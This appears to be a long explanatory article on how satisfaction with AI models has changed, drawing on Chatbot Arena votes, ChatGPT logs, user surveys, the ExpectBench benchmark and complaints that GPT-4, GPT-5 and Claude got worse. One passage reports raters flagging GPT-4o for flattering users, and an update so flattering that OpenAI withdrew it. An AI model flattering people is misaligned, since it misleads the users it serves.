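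It also requires old models to stay on the site. Chen and colleagues suggest including a fixed set of reference models among those people rate, and reporting the adjusted figures beside the raw ones. The raw figures still matter, because people who need more from an assistant than they did a year ago are less satisfied with the old one. A stricter version would have people rate the same saved answers at intervals, so that the questions couldn't change either. Chen and colleagues also recommend asking, for every comparison, which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. The same problem affects training data, where an answer that passed in 2023 might fail a year later.

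Arena already uses a frozen model as a reference, but to make scores comparable across dates. Its scores depend only on the differences between models, so the site needs a fixed point. LMArena, the organisation that took over the site, sets the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B at 1114 every time it calculates the leaderboard, according to its post *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. This can't show whether voters' standards have risen, because Mixtral's score stays at 1114 even if voters reject its answers more often. When a rating counts "both are bad" as a tie, as Chen and colleagues' ratings do, extra rejections of every pair only pull the scores closer together, which could also happen if the models became more alike.

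### A forecast or a standard

In expectation-disconfirmation theory, an expectation is usually a forecast about a particular product. An Arena voter can't forecast how Model A will do because she doesn't know which model it is. She may have a rough forecast for the models the site is likely to draw, or a standard that she applies to any assistant, however well she expects it to do. Either could rise as models improve, and either rise would produce the votes that Chen and colleagues found.

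They favour a category-wide standard and explain it with adaptation-level theory. An experiment could test whether voters judge answers against that standard or against a forecast of how good the answers will be. Telling voters that both answers came from 2023 models would lower their forecast without changing what they need from an answer. If they still rejected both answers as often, they would be applying a standard.

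Either way, expectations about the particular model can't explain the harsher votes. The votes support a contrast effect in which voters compare a model with AI assistants in general. Most tests of the theory instead measure what people expected of the product they went on to use.

The researchers tested whether voters' standards shift a lot with each model they see. Because Arena chooses models at random from its current mix, some voters see a very strong model just before judging a frozen pair. If each experience shifted their standard a lot, these voters should be harsher, but they weren't. When the previous model was 100 rating points stronger, the share of "both are bad" votes changed by −0.11 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about −0.29 to +0.07.

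This limits how quickly standards can adjust. Across months, a 100-point rise in the average rating of Arena's models was associated with a 7.3-point rise in "both are bad" votes. If voters adjusting to better models explained all of that relationship, the upper end of the interval, 0.07, would mean that one battle moves the standard by about 1% of the distance. In Frederick and Loewenstein's example, the encyclopedia salesman's standard moved half the distance every day. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a standard would have to build up over many conversations, perhaps mostly outside Arena.

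Better models may not be the cause of the harsher votes. The log doesn't show which other assistants a voter had used, so the only direct evidence about exposure is the voter's previous battle, which showed no effect. The relationship across months can't establish the cause either, because the average model rating rose almost in a straight line, with a correlation of 0.99 with the date. Anything else that changed steadily would fit as well, including harder questions and the loss of novelty. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which people use a stronger or weaker assistant and then rate the same saved answers.

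The votes also don't show whether people have raised their standards or are checking answers more closely. Someone who has learned that assistants invent references may start checking them, and find a false one in an answer she would have accepted a year earlier. Her threshold r is the same but the perceived quality q has fallen, so in the theory's terms her perceived performance has changed and her expectation may not have. The researchers count both higher standards and closer checking as becoming "pickier", and suggest separating them by asking people to rate answers with known flaws. If voters notice more of the flaws, they are checking more closely.

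### Did better models make people any happier?

The strong claim predicts that satisfaction with the newest models stays flat as they improve, and at first sight Arena's figures match it. The average rating of the models on the site rose by 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024. A random model from the later battles would be expected to score about 78% against one from the earlier battles, counting a tie as half a win. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across all battles was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

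Over the same period, the share for unchanged pairs rose by 17.8 points. Better models must therefore have lowered the overall share by about 16.6 points, which would have taken it from 19.4% to about 3% if voters had kept their original standard. This is an approximation, because the unchanged pairs were not the same as the pairs in all battles, but the effects of better models and harsher voting almost cancelled out.

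Voters later became less likely to reject both answers in battles between the top 25 models, according to *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026), a talk about Arena's data by a member of its staff. They rejected both in about 17–20% of these battles before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The share fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, and to about 9% by early 2026.

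The share of votes rejecting both answers dropped sharply for maths questions, from a starting level of 25–27%. It fell less for creative writing and changed little for expert questions about medicine, finance and law. For expert software questions, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

Dissatisfaction kept falling for more than a year after o1's release. Under the strong claim, a sudden advance should please people only until they get used to it, because the gap between experience and expectation depends on the pace of improvement. So either models improved faster and faster, or quality affects satisfaction in its own right. The second explanation is simpler and agrees with most of the consumer studies.

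Gostev's results can't show whether voters kept getting harsher, because the top 25 models change over time and he was not comparing the same unchanged pairs. He thinks people's expectations and questions have both changed, which could explain why dissatisfaction sometimes rose while models improved.

The site also changed in May 2025, when it began letting visitors continue after a vote with a new pair of models. These models usually receive the previous winning answer as part of the conversation. About 30% of the votes that LMArena analysed in 2025 came from these later rounds. Starting from a good answer could make both new answers better.

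A stricter test would compare verdicts on identical questions from different years, and enough conversation text may exist to run it. LMArena released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, with their full text and "both are bad" votes, and Arena (2026) claims more than 82 million votes in total. No one seems to have repeated the analysis of pairs of frozen models on votes after August 2024.

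The paper is also too new to have drawn much response from other researchers. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita covered it in an article titled *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* ("Did ChatGPT use to answer better?"), but wrongly reported that users had stopped distinguishing better answers from worse ones. In the 2024 votes, people picked the stronger model as often as before but were less willing to call either answer good enough.

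## ChatGPT logs and user surveys: satisfaction as assistants improved

Ratings of Arena's frozen models show the effect of changing only the raters. In ordinary use the assistant changes too, because companies keep replacing the model behind the product. The strong claim that only the gap between expectations and performance matters implies that users of a steadily improving assistant should be no happier from one year to the next.

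The best public evidence comes from OpenAI's own logs. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied reactions rose as the product improved.

### Satisfaction inferred from the next message

The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025 and picked one user message from each. GPT-5 read the message, up to ten earlier ones and the next two. It then labelled the interaction good, bad or unknown, depending on whether the user's next message expressed satisfaction with the answer. OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the model. The method misses the dissatisfaction of users who leave without sending another message.

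Among interactions classified as good or bad, the good share rose from about 75% in late 2024 to just over 80% by July 2025.

The labels are not very accurate. Three people labelled 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, seeing the user's messages but not the assistant's answers. The researchers compared GPT-5's labels with the majority's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5 scored 0.14, and the people agreed with one another only slightly better, at 0.20.

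A second check compared GPT-5's labels with users' thumbs ratings on about 60,000 messages from June 2024 to June 2025. GPT-5 labelled the interaction good 9.5 times as often as bad after a thumbs-up, but used the two labels about equally often after a thumbs-down. The classifier therefore identifies satisfied users fairly well but misses many dissatisfied ones.

Errors like these don't necessarily undermine the trend. Suppose that thumbs ratings show what users really think, and let s be the share of users who are satisfied. Of the interactions labelled good or bad, the classifier calls 90.5% good when the user is satisfied and 50% when the user is dissatisfied, so

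share labelled good = 0.905·s + 0.5·(1 − s)

With these error rates, a good share of 75% means that 62% of users were satisfied, and a good share of 80% means that 74% were. If the error rates stayed constant, satisfaction rose by more than the measured 5 points. But if they changed, satisfaction may not have risen at all. For example, the good share would also have risen from 75% to 80%, with no change in satisfaction, if the classifier had begun to label 63% of dissatisfied users' interactions as good instead of 50%.

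That could happen if people learned to correct an assistant calmly. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, studied 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. One user asked for an Instagram profile for an Apple Watch shop, disliked the result and replied "SHORTER", which an outsider might take for a routine request.

Saito and colleagues tested how well models could identify the dissatisfied users from their next message alone. On their measure, a perfect detector scores 100% and random guessing scores 17.8%, the share of messages that followed a dissatisfying answer. GPT-5.1 scored about 26%, and a small model trained for the task scored 33%. The same small model scored 32% when it read only the assistant's answer, so the user's reply added almost nothing. The sample is small, but the results suggest that users often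 don't express their dissatisfaction in what they write.

### Different tasks and different users

ChatGPT's users also changed what they asked for, which could have raised the ratio by itself, because the ratio differs widely between topics. Over the whole period, Chatterji and colleagues report more than seven good interactions for every bad one in conversations about relationships, games and small talk, compared with 2.7 in technical help and 1.7 in multimedia, which is mostly images.

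The two topics with the worst ratios, technical help and multimedia, together went from 14% of messages in July 2024 to about 12% a year later, too small a change to matter much. Technical help fell from 12% to about 5%, while multimedia rose from 2% to just over 7%.

Requests for information or advice got better reactions than requests to produce something, and their share of messages rose from about 46% to 52%. This shift could explain a five-point rise in the share of good reactions only if nearly all requests for information or advice went well and nearly all other messages went badly. With a more realistic difference, such as 83% good against 75%, the shift would explain about half a point.

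The move away from work is harder to dismiss. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. If people are easier to please outside work, that shift would raise the ratio. It could explain the whole five points if interactions went well 25 percentage points more often outside work. That is a large difference, but we can't rule it out because the paper doesn't give separate ratios for work and non-work messages. Questions may also have become easier within each category.

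The mix of users also changed. Daily messages grew almost sixfold in the year to June 2025, partly because many new users joined. New users may be easier to please than long-time users, and dissatisfied users may send fewer messages or leave, so later months may contain fewer complaints.

The researchers also excluded deleted conversations and deactivated accounts, which may bias the trend the other way. If they applied these rules when they drew the sample, unhappy users from 2024 would have had more time to delete their accounts than unhappy users from 2025. Satisfaction in the earlier months would then look higher than it was, and the true improvement would be larger than the measured one.

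Some evidence suggests that people who kept using ChatGPT did not tire of it. Messages per active user grew in every group of users who had joined at about the same time. The earliest group's total messages, which also reflect the loss of people who left, fell somewhat during 2023, began to grow again in late 2024 and had reached their highest level by 2025. Increased use by those who stayed had more than made up for the departures. However, people may send more messages because an assistant has become useful for more things, or because they have to ask again when an answer is poor.

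The best test would calculate the good-to-bad ratio separately for each of these groups, as the paper does for the share of non-work messages, and would include everyone who later left. If the ratio rose for the same people doing the same kinds of task, neither a change in the mix of users nor easier tasks could explain the increase.

### How long would the rise have to last?

Even a real rise in satisfaction over nine months doesn't refute the strong claim that only the gap between experience and expectation matters. In the moving-expectation model, that gap depends on the pace of improvement. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, a new image generator in March 2025 and the reasoning model o3 in April 2025. If these releases made ChatGPT improve faster than before, users would have been more pleasantly surprised for a while, and so more satisfied.

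If the strong claim is right, the ratio should fall back towards its old level when progress slows. The published data end too early to test this. They are evidence against only the version in which expectations catch up almost at once and improvement is steady, because the ratio would then have stayed flat.

The rise in satisfaction is compatible with the harsher votes on Chatbot Arena, because people can become less willing to accept an old model's answers while becoming happier with a product whose model keeps improving.

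### What surveys found in 2025 and 2026

Asking people directly in surveys avoids the classifier's errors. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) collected 388 responses in late 2025, mostly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks. Their comparisons of assistants use the 237 people in the second wave. About 80% of those who described their habits used an assistant daily, and most used several. Each person rated every assistant they had used in the past six months from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 5 (extremely satisfied).

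The leading assistants scored almost the same, with Claude at 3.80 and ChatGPT and DeepSeek both at 3.78. Only Llama, at 2.95, fell below the midpoint, but only 21 people rated it.

The strong claim could explain the near-identical scores, because products of different quality would score alike if each product's users expected the quality they got. But the leading assistants may also have been about equally good for what people used them for. The survey measured neither expectations nor quality, so it can't separate these explanations. Awan and colleagues add that a five-point scale may hide real differences, because most people who keep using a product choose 3 or 4.

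The comparison between free and paid ChatGPT has the same problem. Paying users averaged 3.87 and free users 3.72, but the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps subscribers got a better product but also expected more for their money. Or, just as possibly, the survey was too small to detect an effect. With 69 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.2 to +0.5 points. To support the theory, a survey would have to show that subscribers expected more and thought the answers were better, yet were no more satisfied.

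People who had used ChatGPT for longer were slightly more satisfied with it (ρ = 0.18, n = 139), though the correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation. If novelty wore off or standards rose with experience, longer-term users should be less satisfied. But Awan and colleagues attribute the positive correlation to survivorship bias, meaning that dissatisfied users had already left.

Average satisfaction can rise because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 100 people start using an assistant, and half rate it 4 and half rate it 2, for an average of 3. If 10% of the satisfied half and 50% of the dissatisfied half leave, 45 people who rate it 4 and 25 who rate it 2 remain. The average is now 3.29, although nobody has changed their rating. To show whether long-term users become happier, a survey would have to follow the same people for months and keep asking those who leave.

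The largest difference in the survey was between people who had started with ChatGPT, who rated it 4.16, and those who had tried another assistant first, who rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that the second group judged ChatGPT by expectations they had formed elsewhere, which would be a contrast effect. However, 39 of the 139 ChatGPT users had started with another assistant, and only 12 had switched to ChatGPT from another main assistant. Most of the 39 therefore probably still preferred a different assistant, and people naturally rate their second choice lower.

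People who used more assistants tended to be less satisfied with Claude (ρ = −0.39, n = 45). Using rival assistants may have raised their standards, or dissatisfaction may have led them to try rivals. The correlation was weaker and not statistically significant for ChatGPT and Gemini.

Larger independent surveys exist, but repeated ones have barely begun. The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), which scores industries from 0 to 100, first covered AI platforms in March 2026. According to ACSI's *Press Release AI Platforms Study 2026* (2026), 2,711 US adults gave six platforms an overall score of 73. ACSI's *AI Platforms* (2026) lists the individual scores, which ACSI promises to update twice a year. The table compares the four assistants that appear in both surveys.

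| Assistant | Awan and colleagues, late 2025 (1–5) | ACSI, March 2026 (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3.80 | 73 |
| ChatGPT | 3.78 | 73 |
| Gemini | 3.51 | 76 |
| Grok | 3.50 | 71 |

Gemini came well behind Claude and ChatGPT among the Reddit users but first among the general public, so the choice of respondents matters at least as much as the differences between products. The surveys also disagree about payment. According to a copy of ACSI's full report, *2026美国民众AI认知调研报告* (2026), on a Chinese research site, people who pay are more satisfied, and the difference is largest for ChatGPT. Paying may buy a better experience, or people may pay for products they already like.

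A single score of 73 can't show whether satisfaction is rising. If scores in later surveys stay near 73 for several years while assistants improve greatly, that would fit the strong claim, provided the mix of respondents stays similar. A steady rise would count against it, although scores could also rise because dissatisfied users left.

YouGov reduced that last problem by surveying former users as well as current ones. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* reports net satisfaction scores of 56.2 for Claude and 46.5 for Gemini between March and July 2026. Each score combines five months of answers, so it doesn't show a trend either. Repeating the survey with the same rule for including former users would be a better test than repeating one that covers only current users.

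### ExpectBench and unmet wants

One benchmark seems to show that assistants fall far short of expectations. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, built ExpectBench from WildChat's 4.8 million conversations. They used a language model to read users' follow-up messages and list what each user had wanted but not received, which produced 34,876 "expectations" for 12,000 opening requests, about three each. Six models answered the opening requests, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it met the listed wants. GPT-4o itself had the highest average, only 2.72, and the other five were small open-weight models.

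The selection of conversations explains much of this low score. The researchers kept only conversations of 3 to 15 turns with a clear, usable request in the follow-ups, which excluded anyone who got what they needed from the first answer and left. They also removed coding and maths, where an answer can be plainly right. In the remaining conversations, they recorded only the wants that the first answer had missed.

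Suppose a user has ten wants, and the first answer satisfies seven. ExpectBench then contains only the other three. A new model that scores 5 on the seven easy wants and 2.7 on the three difficult ones averages 4.3 across all ten, but its ExpectBench score is 2.7. The benchmark is useful to developers because it measures how well models handle the requests that earlier assistants missed, but it does not measure overall satisfaction.

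In one example, a man asked for a cover letter for a teaching job. His follow-ups began "Great" and asked for three paragraphs without his contact details. He later praised another draft but wanted it less grandiose and more fun, then found the next one too excited and asked for a joke. He also wanted the letter to say he was eager to begin life in America after returning from China. The extracted list includes the humour, the shorter length and the return from China, but none of his praise.

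In the theory's terms, these are wants, since nothing suggests that this man had predicted a letter with a joke in it. He may have expected to revise the first draft several times, in which case needing revisions didn't disconfirm his expectations. He may also have discovered some of his wants by reading the drafts. Li and colleagues also asked models to guess users' wants from the opening request alone. Given ten guesses, the best model covered only about 40% of those wants. They conclude that models don't understand what users value, but anyone would find it hard to fill in a request that leaves so much unsaid.

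The scores therefore can't support or refute expectation-disconfirmation theory. Because the list of wants is fixed, higher scores for newer models would show only that their answers had improved. To test for rising standards, researchers could collect new follow-ups each year from people making similar requests. If users kept asking for more after answers that would have satisfied earlier users, their wants would have grown. To find out whether their expectations had changed too, researchers would have to ask users what they expect before showing them the answer.

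## Complaints of decline: GPT-4 in 2023, GPT-5 and Claude in 2025

Users who want more than an assistant gives them often conclude that it has got worse. They make the same complaint whether the product has changed, their standards have risen, or both. The mix of these causes differed across three large waves of complaints, about GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude.

### GPT-4 and the heavy-use explanation

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within three months some paying users thought it was getting worse. On 14 June, one user in Futurism's *Touching Grass* described a "steady degradation" over the previous week and a loss of creativity and liveliness.

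Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, denied on 13 July 2023 that GPT-4 had got worse. He said that each new version was smarter than the previous one. His hypothesis, reproduced in Digital Trends (2023), was that people who use the model more heavily start to notice faults they had missed. He also asked for examples and attributed one to a bug, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber"*.

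Under Welinder's hypothesis, a user's perception of a model's performance can fall even if neither her standards nor the model's quality has changed. Suppose one answer in 50 contains a fault. A user who asks five questions a week gets a faulty answer about every ten weeks. If she works up to 50 questions a week, she gets one about every week, so the model seems worse to her.

Willison (2023), a software developer who blogs about language models, also thought it more likely that people were noticing flaws once the novelty had worn off. But he complained that OpenAI published no release notes, so developers could not know what had changed.

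According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick said that the GPT-4 model available to developers through the API had stayed the same since mid-March, while ChatGPT was changing constantly. Welinder's explanation could therefore have been right for API users but incomplete for ChatGPT users.

### The March and June versions compared

Within a week of Welinder's denial, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) published tests of the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They sent both versions the same questions through the API, with the randomness of the answers set low. The table gives results from the revised version of their paper.

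| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers", a number puzzle | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Code that ran exactly as written | 52% | 10% |
| Code that worked once extra text was removed | 52% | 70% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia lookups | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion-survey questions answered at all | 97.6% | 22.1% |

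Several of these changes are in formatting. The June version put triple quote marks around its code, which help a chat window display the code neatly but stop a program from running it. Without the extra text, the June code was right more often than the March code, although with only 50 problems that gain could be partly luck. The big improvement on the Wikipedia questions has a similar cause, since the March version sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a form that the surrounding software couldn't read.

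The sharpest dispute was over the fall in accuracy on prime numbers. The researchers had asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version's answers averaged about four characters, usually just "No", compared with about 638 for the March version. The first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "composite" would have scored zero.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published by AI as Normal Technology, criticised this design. It reported a test on 500 composite numbers, in which the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". It concluded that neither version could test for primes and that only the guess had changed. The article distinguishes a model's capabilities, which come from its long and expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which companies adjust regularly with cheaper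 fine-tuning. A model can keep an ability but stop displaying it in response to a particular prompt.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 composite numbers, and the March version still scored 84%. The two results are compatible because the critics excluded composites with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts, whereas Chen's team drew theirs at random. About 95% of composites in that range have such a factor, so a model that checked only for factors below 30 and called everything else prime would score about 97% on the revised test but get all of the critics' composites wrong. The March version's 84% therefore doesn't show that it could properly test whether a number is prime.

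The critics' distinction between capability and behaviour answers the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable, but not the users' complaint. Someone who had learned to get good answers by asking for step-by-step reasoning now got worse ones. In the theory's terms, perceived performance fell because the product had changed, even if a different prompt could still get good answers. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that a change in behaviour can disrupt people's working methods much as a loss of capability would.

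The tests used narrow questions sent through the API rather than ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and they did not measure user satisfaction. Zou, one of the researchers, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very hard to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general. Zaharia said they were not accusing OpenAI of deliberately degrading the model.

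So the product had changed by June 2023, and some users had probably become harder to please. On Chatbot Arena, votes on models that had not changed, including the June version of GPT-4, became harsher over the following year. No one knows how much each cause contributed to the complaints.

### GPT-5: what OpenAI promised and what arrived

Expectations of GPT-5 had more than two years to build. *The Wall Street Journal* reported a delay in December 2024, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced another in April 2025 (*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*). At the launch on 7 August 2025, OpenAI promised its "smartest, fastest, most useful model yet" (Sternlicht, 2025, *Here's everything in GPT-5 that's new and different*). Altman compared the new ChatGPT to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything" (Geek News Central, 2025, *With GPT-5's Launch, OpenAI Has Removed Older Models*).

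GPT-5 in ChatGPT relied on an "autoswitcher" to decide whether a quick model or a slower reasoning model should answer. The autoswitcher failed for much of launch day, and Altman wrote the next day that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (post reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Quality was uneven even when GPT-5's switcher worked. The business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Willison quotes, observed that people using GPT-5 sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst. At its lowest reasoning level, GPT-5 ranked below the older GPT-4.1 in one index. By Anderson's Swedish estimates, such inconsistency is enough to lower satisfaction.

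OpenAI had also removed the older models. TechRound lists eight, including the reasoning model o3 and the previous default, GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some people's working routines broke, while others missed a personality they had grown attached to. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user called the launch a bait-and-switch and said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

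OpenAI reversed course within a day, when Altman said Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. He later admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer. OpenAI says it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, and users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o to keep it.

### Faults, losses and disappointed expectations

The broken switcher can explain complaints about stupid answers on the first day. It can't explain why people still wanted GPT-4o back months later.

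The loss of a familiar product explains those requests better. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that 402 of 1,482 posts from the campaign, about 27%, expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o. Other users described the hours they had spent learning its quirks and building their work around it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a larger collection by theme and found 8,548 posts about people's experiences with GPT-4o and 8,787 about OpenAI's conduct and trustworthiness. Many of the complaints were therefore about the company's behaviour, and better answers from GPT-5 would not have settled them.

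People who had used GPT-4o daily expected ChatGPT to keep behaving as it had. That expectation came from their own use rather than from OpenAI's promises, and GPT-5 fell short of it. Removing GPT-4o would have upset the same people even if OpenAI had promised less for GPT-5.

Disappointment with the promises is the hardest of the three to show, because nobody seems to have surveyed users about their expectations before 7 August. Geek News Central describes people who were disappointed within a day because GPT-5 still answered basic questions badly, as the theory would predict after talk of a PhD-level expert. But raised expectations and worse answers can both lower ratings, so a low rating doesn't show which was the cause.

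Some users may also have judged GPT-5 against its rivals rather than against GPT-4o or the launch claims. One commenter in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) conceded that GPT-5 sometimes surpassed GPT-4o but said it still trailed competitors on some tasks.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 without their names

A blind comparison removes the effects of the promises and the resentment over GPT-4o's removal. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, funded and ran one. It paid 490 people to hold 850 conversations in which both models answered the same prompt, labeled "Model A" and "Model B" in random order. The raters wrote their own prompts on personal matters, such as sensitive advice, venting and casual chat. Surge left out science and advanced reasoning.

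Raters preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called 9% a tie. GPT-4o's lead is too uncertain to call a clear preference, as Surge's conclusion does. If the conversations were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the lead would run from about −1 to +11 percentage points. Some people rated more than one conversation, so the true interval is probably a little wider.

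The raters did notice some of the differences users had described. They flagged GPT-4o for flattery in 9% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2%. They also found GPT-4o less robotic, though they flagged both models for sounding robotic more than half the time. GPT-5 did better at asking follow-up questions. OpenAI had deliberately reduced flattery after it had to withdraw an especially flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, so people who found GPT-5 cooler were responding to a real change. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, argues that the cooler model was not less empathetic.

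A lead of about five points on the topics where GPT-4o's admirers missed it most seems too small to explain the scale of the backlash. Much of the anger probably came from GPT-5's launch and GPT-4o's removal. But Surge's test used paid raters, and one conversation can't reproduce the experience of people who had confided in GPT-4o for a year. Surge also called one GPT-5 model directly, so raters never encountered the faulty switcher.

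An anonymous developer's blind-voting website received more attention but gives weaker evidence. According to VentureBeat, it showed visitors pairs of short, unformatted answers and told them at the end which model they had favoured. A slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5. Posting was voluntary and VentureBeat gives no totals, so the result could reflect who wanted to share a score.

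### Claude in August and September 2025

Claude users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025, and this time the provider found they were right. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problems to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Began | Fixed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | From 4 September | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for very long inputs |
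| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
| Faulty word selection | 25–26 August | 4 and 12 September | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next word |

The first bug initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message.

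A fault that affects a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. If it hits a fraction p of requests at random, someone who sends n requests will meet it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.008, that probability is about 30% after 44 requests. But the faults clustered, because a conversation that had gone to the wrong server usually stayed there. Some people therefore got a run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong, and Anthropic received contradictory reports.

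Anthropic checked each change before and after making it, using benchmarks, spot checks and trials with small groups of users. These checks missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the tests were noisy. At first, a benchmark could have shown only a small drop. If 0.8% of 1,000 questions went to the wrong server and Claude failed all of them, a score that is normally 80% would fall by about 0.6 points, less than its standard error of about 1.3 points.

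Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Although complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers didn't connect them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic announced on its status page, in *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes on 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared.

The complaints were right overall, but some people may have blamed the bugs for answers that Claude would have got wrong anyway. Even in the worst hour, 84% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the correct servers, and Anthropic says it couldn't at first distinguish the reports from ordinary variation in feedback.

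Anthropic also stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Its account of the bugs is detailed enough to be credible, but outsiders cannot verify this broader claim.

### Confirmed and denied changes since then

Similar complaints about Claude Code spread in March and April 2026. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD. According to the analysis, Claude began in late February to read fewer files before editing code and to make more mistakes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis was probably based on a misreading of some of the data. He said Claude was reasoning as much as before, but the tool no longer displayed all of its reasoning.

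By 23 April, Anthropic had confirmed that the tool had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes:

- On 4 March, it lowered the default "effort", which governs how long Claude thinks, from high to medium, because long waits had made the tool seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
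- On 16 April, it told Claude to keep its messages short. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop from this instruction, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

Anthropic made the first change because users had complained that Claude thought for too long. Its tests had shown only slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, and the company judged the speed worth the loss, but users disagreed. The models available through the API were unaffected, so a researcher who tested Claude there would have found nothing wrong.

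The dates allow a rough check of individual complaints. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote that Claude Code had been sloppy for two weeks even though he had set its effort to the maximum. The lower default effort can't explain that, but the bug of 26 March could. Laurenzo's analysis fits the dates less well, because the decline it describes began before 4 March. In early February, Claude had started deciding for itself how much to reason, which might explain the earlier decline, but Anthropic doesn't list that change among the causes.

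Willison (2026), who had doubted the complaints about GPT-4 in 2023, wrote this time that they were grounded in real problems.

OpenAI has also changed how long its models think by default. On 17 September 2025, it gave subscribers a control for GPT-5's thinking time, according to a copy of the announcement in Devicebase's *Voice Updates* (2025). The new default was "Standard", and the previous default for Plus subscribers became an option called "Extended". Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a new 'thinking' control* presents the control as a response to complaints that GPT-5 was too slow. But Plus subscribers who ignored it got less thinking than the week before. If they complained that GPT-5 had become shallower, they could have been right about the product even though the model was the same.

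Other updates have changed a model's answers but kept its name. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in place, and Altman called it "not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*. From such a description, users can learn that something changed but not which of their tasks it might affect.

By late 2026, OpenAI was announcing even small changes to defaults. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 26 October warn that some subscribers may get GPT-6.1 Terra in a preset instead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Such notes address Willison's 2023 complaint about missing documentation, but they can't cover bugs that the company hasn't found, which was the problem with Claude in 2025.

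### Telling the explanations apart

To find out why complaints are rising, a provider can have people rate saved answers again to check whether their standards have changed. It can also ask the live product the same questions at intervals and see whether the answers get worse. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Old answers, rated again | Same questions, asked again | Where complaints concentrate |
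|---|---|---|---|
| Higher standard | Lower ratings | Similar answers | Spread across users, including those on unchanged models |
| Closer checking | Lower ratings, mainly for answers with hidden errors | Similar answers | Heavy users |
| Changed model, setting or prompt | Same ratings | Different answers | People who received the change |
| Loss of a familiar model | Same ratings | A different style, perhaps equal quality | Regular users of the old model, until it returns |
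| Inflated promises | Little change | Answers as good as before or better | People who saw the promises, mostly soon after launch |

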